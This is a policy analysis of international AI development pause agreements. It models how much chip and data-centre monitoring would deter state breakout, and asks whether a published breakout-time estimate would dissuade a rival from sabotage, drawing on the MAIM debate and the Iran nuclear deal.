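
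### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Gan uses a simple game to work out how much monitoring would make cheating a bad bet. He measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce each month, on average, if a secret breakout were under way. Each country ends up with one of four payoffs, in units he chose for illustration:

- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side does not respond in time
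- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it pauses while the other breaks out

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring adds the risk that the other side will discover the breakout and restart, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. The amount needed follows in four steps:

1. Compared with racing, a successful breakout gains 2.2 and a mutual pause gains 1.5.
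2. Cheating therefore pays only if its chance of success is above 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent.
3. If findings arrive at random at a rate of m a month, the chance that none arrives within a response window of w months is e^(−m × w).
4. This equals 68 percent when m × w = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (the Greek letter xi), and it measures the temptation to break out.

Monitoring must therefore produce at least ξ / w findings a month. With a 12-month window, that is 0.383 / 12, or 0.032 a month, an average wait of 31 months for a finding. At that rate, a country that cheated would have only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time.

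So an agreement can deter a breakout attempt that would succeed 68 percent of the time. Such an agreement would meet Graybeal's aim but not the American standard of detecting a violation in time to respond.

A cautious government may not want to rely on assumptions about its rival's payoffs, which it cannot observe. If the rival valued a successful breakout at 6 instead of 3.2, ξ would rise to 1.2, and deterrence would require a 70 percent chance of timely detection.

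Suppose the government wants a 90 percent chance of a finding within the window, whatever its rival is thinking. The chance of no finding must then be 10 percent, so m must be ln(10) / 12, or 0.19 findings a month. That is one every five months on average, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Both requirements rise as Gan's follower gets closer to being able to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month for a 90% chance | Average wait at 90% |
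|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 5.2 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 3.7 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 2.5 months |

If inspectors came every three months, they would make four visits in a 12-month window, and each visit would need a 44 percent chance of exposing the breakout for the overall chance to reach 90 percent. Two years later, the window would leave time for at most two visits, and each would need a 68 percent chance. These odds seem achievable for chips missing from a declared site, but they are much harder to reach for chips that inspectors never knew about.

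Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. If it produced one every five years on average, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one during a three-year pause. A government that restarted its program after every alarm would probably end the agreement by mistake, so governments would need time to confirm each alarm.

### When monitoring costs too much

In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 units for each finding a month it would produce. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country would accept monitoring that would produce more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

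Deterrence needs 0.383 / w findings a month, where w is the window in months. To stay within the budget of 0.056 findings a month, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause and falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter a breakout, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to them.

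Even on the first day, meeting the 90 percent standard would cost 5.2 units, more than three times the gain from pausing. The most that either country would pay is enough for only a 49 percent chance of timely detection. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent for the countries to afford the standard at the start, and further as the window shrank.

Cheaper monitoring and faster responses make the agreement last longer. The table gives the last month in which it holds.

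| Cost of monitoring | Restart takes no time | Restart takes 1 month | Restart takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gan's main case | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

At half the cost and with an instant restart, the agreement holds for as long as the game applies, because after month 31.8 a breakout could not succeed before the 36-month pause ends. In the main case, each month spent restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

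Gan chose the figure of 27, and real monitoring might be far cheaper. If network taps cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of a data centre, equipment is unlikely to use up the gains from an agreement. The bigger problem with monitoring is probably that it exposes military and commercial secrets, a drawback Gan leaves out of the game. Methods that check a data centre without revealing its work could therefore be more useful than methods that are only cheap.

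The agreement would be much shorter if the follower could catch up in about eight months, which the chip estimates suggested was closer to China's position than Gan's 12 months. It would last only 2.5 months at the main cost and roughly 18 months at half that cost.

Gan calculates that the pause would carry about a third less risk of catastrophe if the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research. Cooperation would then be more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

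The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main game, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would still rather race than wait while a cheater pulled ahead. With the risks from Gan's wider scenario, an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather accept cheating than restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter a cheater. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So a government that feared AI more would be easier to cheat, unless it had another way to respond.

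### Leaving with notice

Most arms treaties also let a state leave openly. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, which would apply only to a state that withdrew because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement starting to catch up.

Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites. START required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

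When a state leaves openly, its notice period adds to the time other states have to respond. If the state gives four months' notice, respects its limits until the notice ends, and then needs six months to break out, the others have ten months to decide and act, and they don't need to detect anything first. The 12 months' notice that MIRI proposes would give them 18 months. By the breakout standard alone, longer notice is better.

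But a notice period can also delay the response to cheating. If a leader that caught a follower cheating had to wait four months before restarting, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 6.9 + 4, or 10.9 months, for the agreement to hold. In Gan's main case, the agreement would then fail before month 4 instead of at month 18.9. With 12 months' notice, it could not hold at all. Negotiators could avoid this by letting a country restart as soon as the other side had clearly broken the agreement, and requiring notice only for other withdrawals. They would then need a quick way to settle what counts as a clear breach.

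Other members may also dispute whether a state has left at all. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, then withdrew in 2003. Many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

### An invented agreement, stage by stage

Suppose two countries freeze their chip stocks, register every chip and limit their models so that the central estimate of open breakout time is 32 months. As in the earlier example, there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is less than 12 months. The table uses the 12-month figure.

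Three routes need separate estimates. In an open breakout, a state expels the inspectors and uses all its chips. A state could instead secretly use half the chips in its declared data centres. Under Gan's rule for compute, research would then run at 0.71 times the speed, so the low estimate becomes 17 months. The third route is a covert project on hidden chips. The table lists 36 months for this route, which is the short end of the earlier range for Plan A.

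All the inputs in this comparison are invented. Inspectors visit declared sites every three months, and each visit has a 44 percent chance of exposing secret use. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would together produce 0.1 findings a month about a hidden project. Detection counts as complete when the chance of a finding reaches 90 percent. After a confirmed breach, either side may respond without notice, and its response takes three months to have an effect.

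| Stage | Open breakout | Secret use of declared chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| Confirm | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Decide | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Act | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 5 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| Low estimate of breakout time | 12 months | 17 months | 36 months |
| Time to spare | 7 months | 1 month short | 5 months |

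The agreement fails on the chips that inspectors can already see. Monthly visits would fix this, because four visits would then take four months, cutting the total time to detect and respond from 18 months to 10.

The fix would work for less than two years if the freeze on chips failed. If chip stocks grew 2.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold, the central estimate of breakout time would fall from 32 months to about 18 in two years, and the low estimate for an open breakout would fall from 12 months to about 7. A breakout that secretly used half the declared chips would then take just under 10 months, and even monthly visits would be slightly too slow.

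## Whether the figure would dissuade a rival from sabotage

Even if an agreement leaves enough time to detect and answer a breakout, a frightened rival may still attack first. The best-known explanation is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could develop weapons so quickly that even nuclear-armed rivals would be at its mercy. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, perhaps starting with covert interference and escalating to missile strikes. They expect this threat to deter any state from making a bid for dominance, and call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction,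 or MAIM.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that spies could hardly tell when a rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and that sabotage would only delay a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

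In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without the theory. They also argue that a somewhat vague line can deter, as one seems to deter cyberattacks on the American power grid, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections.

Whoever is right, a rival that feels pressure to attack might hold off if it knew that it had time. The argument for reassurance goes like this:

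1. A rival attacks a program only if it expects to be too late otherwise.
2. A long breakout time shows that it will not be too late.
3. The rival believes the figure.
4. Therefore the rival waits.

### What drives sabotage

States may sabotage each other's AI programs even when they are in no hurry. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the American and Chinese programs as players in a one-off game. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

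In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both programs slowed down and neither stopped. These are only a few games, but spying and minor sabotage between the two countries would probably continue whatever the breakout time was.

The figure matters more for attacks that could start a war. Suppose a rival needs nine months to detect a breakout, decide and act, and that a strike now would set the other program back by six months. Suppose also that the estimate is as uncertain as the one for the example program, with a one in ten chance that the true breakout time is less than 40 percent of the central figure. The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

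| Central estimate of breakout time | Chance that nine months is too long | The same chance after a strike | What the strike gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| 24 months | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| 15 months | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| 9 months | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| 6 months | 71% | 34% | 37 points |

A strike is worthwhile for the rival if this gain outweighs the harm it expects from striking. If the rival thinks that a missile strike, including the war it might start, is a tenth as bad as being overpowered, the strike is worthwhile once the estimate falls below about 16 months. A covert cyberattack that it considers a fiftieth as bad as being overpowered is worthwhile at 30 months. Both figures assume that the rival is certain the other side will break out. If it thinks the chance is 50%, a missile strike isn't worthwhile until the estimate falls to about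 11 months.

The premise that a long breakout time would dissuade a rival from sabotage is roughly true of missile strikes but mostly false of covert sabotage. A breakout time of 32 months could remove the case for bombing a data centre, but it would do little to stop someone from planting faulty code in one.

Some rivals would fear what the leader does openly more than a breakout. If an agreement let both sides keep using their best models, the leader's economy and armed forces might pull ahead while it obeyed every rule. Mazarr expects AI to confer power this way, in many small, uneven steps. If he is right, breakout time does not measure the danger these rivals fear most, but they also have less reason to attack, because there would be no single moment when they had to act or lose.

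A third country might need separate reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a state could not respond to an American breakout by restarting a strong program of its own, so it would need a longer breakout time than China would to feel equally safe.

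### How much time a long estimate gives

MIRI argues that if an agreement sets the threshold at fully automated AI research, it is almost too late by then, because the distance from permitted work to a decisive advantage is extremely short. David Abecassis thinks that automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. In reply to his criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the research.

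An agreement with a long breakout time doesn't need to settle how fast a program could finish after crossing the threshold. The rival's margin comes before the threshold, so a fast finish does no harm if the rival has already responded. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, which is close to the argument for a breakout standard.

The weakness is that the chance of being too late rises faster as the breakout estimate gets shorter. In the table, a fall from 32 months to 24 raises that chance by 5 points, while a smaller fall, from 15 months to 9, raises it by 26. Chips and methods accumulate as an agreement ages, so the rival would lose reassurance fastest when it most needed it.

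A rival can also run out of time to act before the other program reaches the threshold, if its planned response stops working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that expected this might attack while cyberattacks still worked, even with years of breakout time left.

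Relying on breakout time conflicts with another proposal for keeping the peace. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike, and to pledge not to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience. These measures protect the country that takes them, but a breakout estimate cannot account for hidden chips, and hardened sites take away the rival's means of responding. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. An agreement that relied on breakout time would have to follow their advice, at least for declared data centres.

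More hopefully, a rival might not be too late even after the threshold. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off networks and vary where it puts its weapons. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would have much less to fear from an American breakout and could manage without the figure. Governments that doubt their nuclear deterrent would survive need reassurance most.

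### Whether the rival would believe it

In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. He divides the ways of preventing an attack on an AI program into protecting the program, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker. A breakout figure is a form of reassurance, so it works only if the other side believes it.

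The rival has good reasons to doubt the figure. Only the companies can measure research uplift well, and the state that supplies the data gains if its rival relaxes. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of making the country's AI progress hard for an enemy to judge, though they call it risky. If Beijing thought Washington was considering this, it would treat any long American estimate of breakout time as part of the strategy.

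Spying would fill only part of the gap. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would struggle to track one another's progress reliably. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise a critical threshold before a competitor reached it.

Publishing a breakout time could frighten a rival more easily than reassure it. If the United States announced a breakout time of 32 months, China would suspect exaggeration, but if it announced 6 months, China would believe it at once.

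Private companies hold the leading American models, and a government may not know what its own companies have built, so it may pass on a wrong figure in good faith. MIRI also thinks that governments may let companies push ahead for fear that stepping in would lose them the race. These problems are serious today but would be smaller under a real agreement. To keep a promise to freeze its chips and limit its models, a government would need authority over its companies, which would also let it demand their records. A rival would want to see that authority in law before it trusted the figure.

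The best argument for publishing an estimate comes from Sarah Kreps, also in the 2025 collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that more openness would give both sides similar expectations. A shared estimate, even a rough one, might then be better than two secret guesses. But Kreps also favours a faster race, because it would shorten the period of doubt. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in his chapter that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

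Kreps's point about doubt seems right, but it supports sharing evidence more than sharing a number. An estimate of 15 months with a range of 6 to 42 would leave Beijing almost as uncertain as before. Beijing would learn something definite from a verified register of chips. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both countries' economic and military secrets.

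### Waiting, and the countdown problem

If the rival believes the figure and the figure is falling, the rival also learns when to attack. In the invented agreement whose freeze on chips fails, the central estimate drops from 32 months to about 18 in two years, or 7 months a year. The missile strike in the earlier calculation becomes worthwhile for the rival once the estimate falls to 16 months, so on signing day the rival's planners could work out that this would happen a little over two years later. The leader's planners could make the same calculation and harden their data centres before that date, which would give the rival a reason to attack sooner.

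An agreement with scheduled end dates, like Iran's, has the same problem even if nobody cheats. The remedy is for the parties to commit to tightening their limits whenever the estimated breakout time drops below 32 months, so that there is no date to plan around. As the earlier discussion of lowering permitted models suggested, this promise would be burdensome to keep, and a rival would probably watch for the first missed adjustment.

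A rival would also have less reason to attack if it had another way to stop the program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements with which a legitimate authority could halt dangerous AI development worldwide. If a rival could trigger a shutdown of declared data centres through an agreed procedure, it could respond faster than by sabotage and with less risk of war. Nobody has designed such a switch in detail, and each side would worry that the other might use it on a pretext.

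A rival might also hold off on sabotage for reasons unrelated to breakout time. Mazarr reports that neither government seems to think a sudden strategic defeat is near. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. If both countries published breakout times tomorrow and no attack followed, that would not show that the figures had prevented one.

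### What the Iranian record can show

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage under their theory with American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, so Iran is a natural test of the argument.

Part of the record supports the idea that a long breakout time dissuades a rival from sabotage. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants in the roughly three years when limits on its program kept breakout time at about a year. The strikes of June 2025 came when breakout time was close to its shortest.

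The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 is evidence against the idea that a long breakout time would dissuade a rival from sabotage. American intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about a year when the United States left the deal it had helped negotiate. Leaving an agreement is not sabotage, but the reassuring estimate did not prevent the withdrawal. A government can object to other parts of a deal, including what happens when its limits expire.

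The timing of the strikes also fits the theory poorly. Iran's breakout time was short before the deal, when nobody bombed the plants, and it was short again five years before the strikes. A short breakout time may have made the strikes more likely, but something else determined when they happened.

The Iranian case alone proves little because the breakout time never changed by itself. In the years when it was long, inspectors also had regular access, sanctions were lighter and the governments were talking. All of these conditions came from the same agreement, so nobody can tell which of them prevented an attack. If the agreement had capped Iran's uranium without easing sanctions, Iran might have left it sooner.

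The comparison with AI is also loose. Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, while the United States and China both have them, which should make either of them slower to strike. But a first Iranian bomb would not have let Iran dominate the United States, and some officials may come to think that superintelligence would let one country dominate others. That belief should make them quicker to strike. The Iranian case cannot show which difference matters more.

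### A public signal or a planning standard

Governments could announce breakout time so that a rival would feel safe enough not to sabotage their data centres. Or negotiators could use it privately to choose limits on chips and models, as the Americans did with centrifuges and uranium before they had a deal to defend.

Negotiators can use the figure privately even with much larger errors, because they mostly need to compare one set of limits with another. In the simple formula, a mistake about research uplift or the yearly gain from methods changes the breakout time for every option by the same proportion. The table compares two sets of limits for the example program, one that lets it gather ten times as many chips in a breakout and one that allows no extra chips.

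| Research uplift | Ten times the chips | No extra chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 months | 46 months | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15 months | 23 months | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 |

A negotiator who doesn't know which row is right still knows that a ban on extra chips lengthens breakout time by about half, and can weigh that against what the other side wants in return. The formula leaves out the effect of chips on the speed of research, so the true increase is probably larger. But a rival deciding whether to attack needs to know which row is right, because 8 months and 31 months would lead it to opposite decisions.

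Negotiators can allow for uncertainty in the estimate by adding a margin, as the 32-month target does, but a rival reading a public figure will look for the worst case.

The Iran nuclear deal used breakout time both as a planning standard and as a public reassurance. Nephew wrote in Brookings that it was one of the most important criteria for the deal. He conceded that reasonable people could doubt whether breakout was a realistic enough risk to build a policy on, but said that it "became a measure of merit". It worked as a planning standard because it let negotiators trade centrifuges against uranium and led to limits that inspectors could count. The public claim of a one-year breakout time drew years of argument about spare centrifuges, machine ratings and secret plants, and it didn't keep the United States in the deal.

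The evidence favours the planning standard. Most of it is reasoning about incentives, because Iran is the only real case, but that case also supports the standard.

Keeping the estimate private would be difficult. Congress would ask how negotiators had chosen the limits, and estimates leak, as the American ones about Iran did in May 2026. A government should therefore write down a range and its assumptions from the start, in a form it could accept seeing published. It should give the rival information that the rival can check, such as the chip register, the inspectors' counts and the rule for tightening the limits. Chinese analysts could then work out their own breakout time for the United States, and Beijing would be more likely to believe their answer than Washington's.
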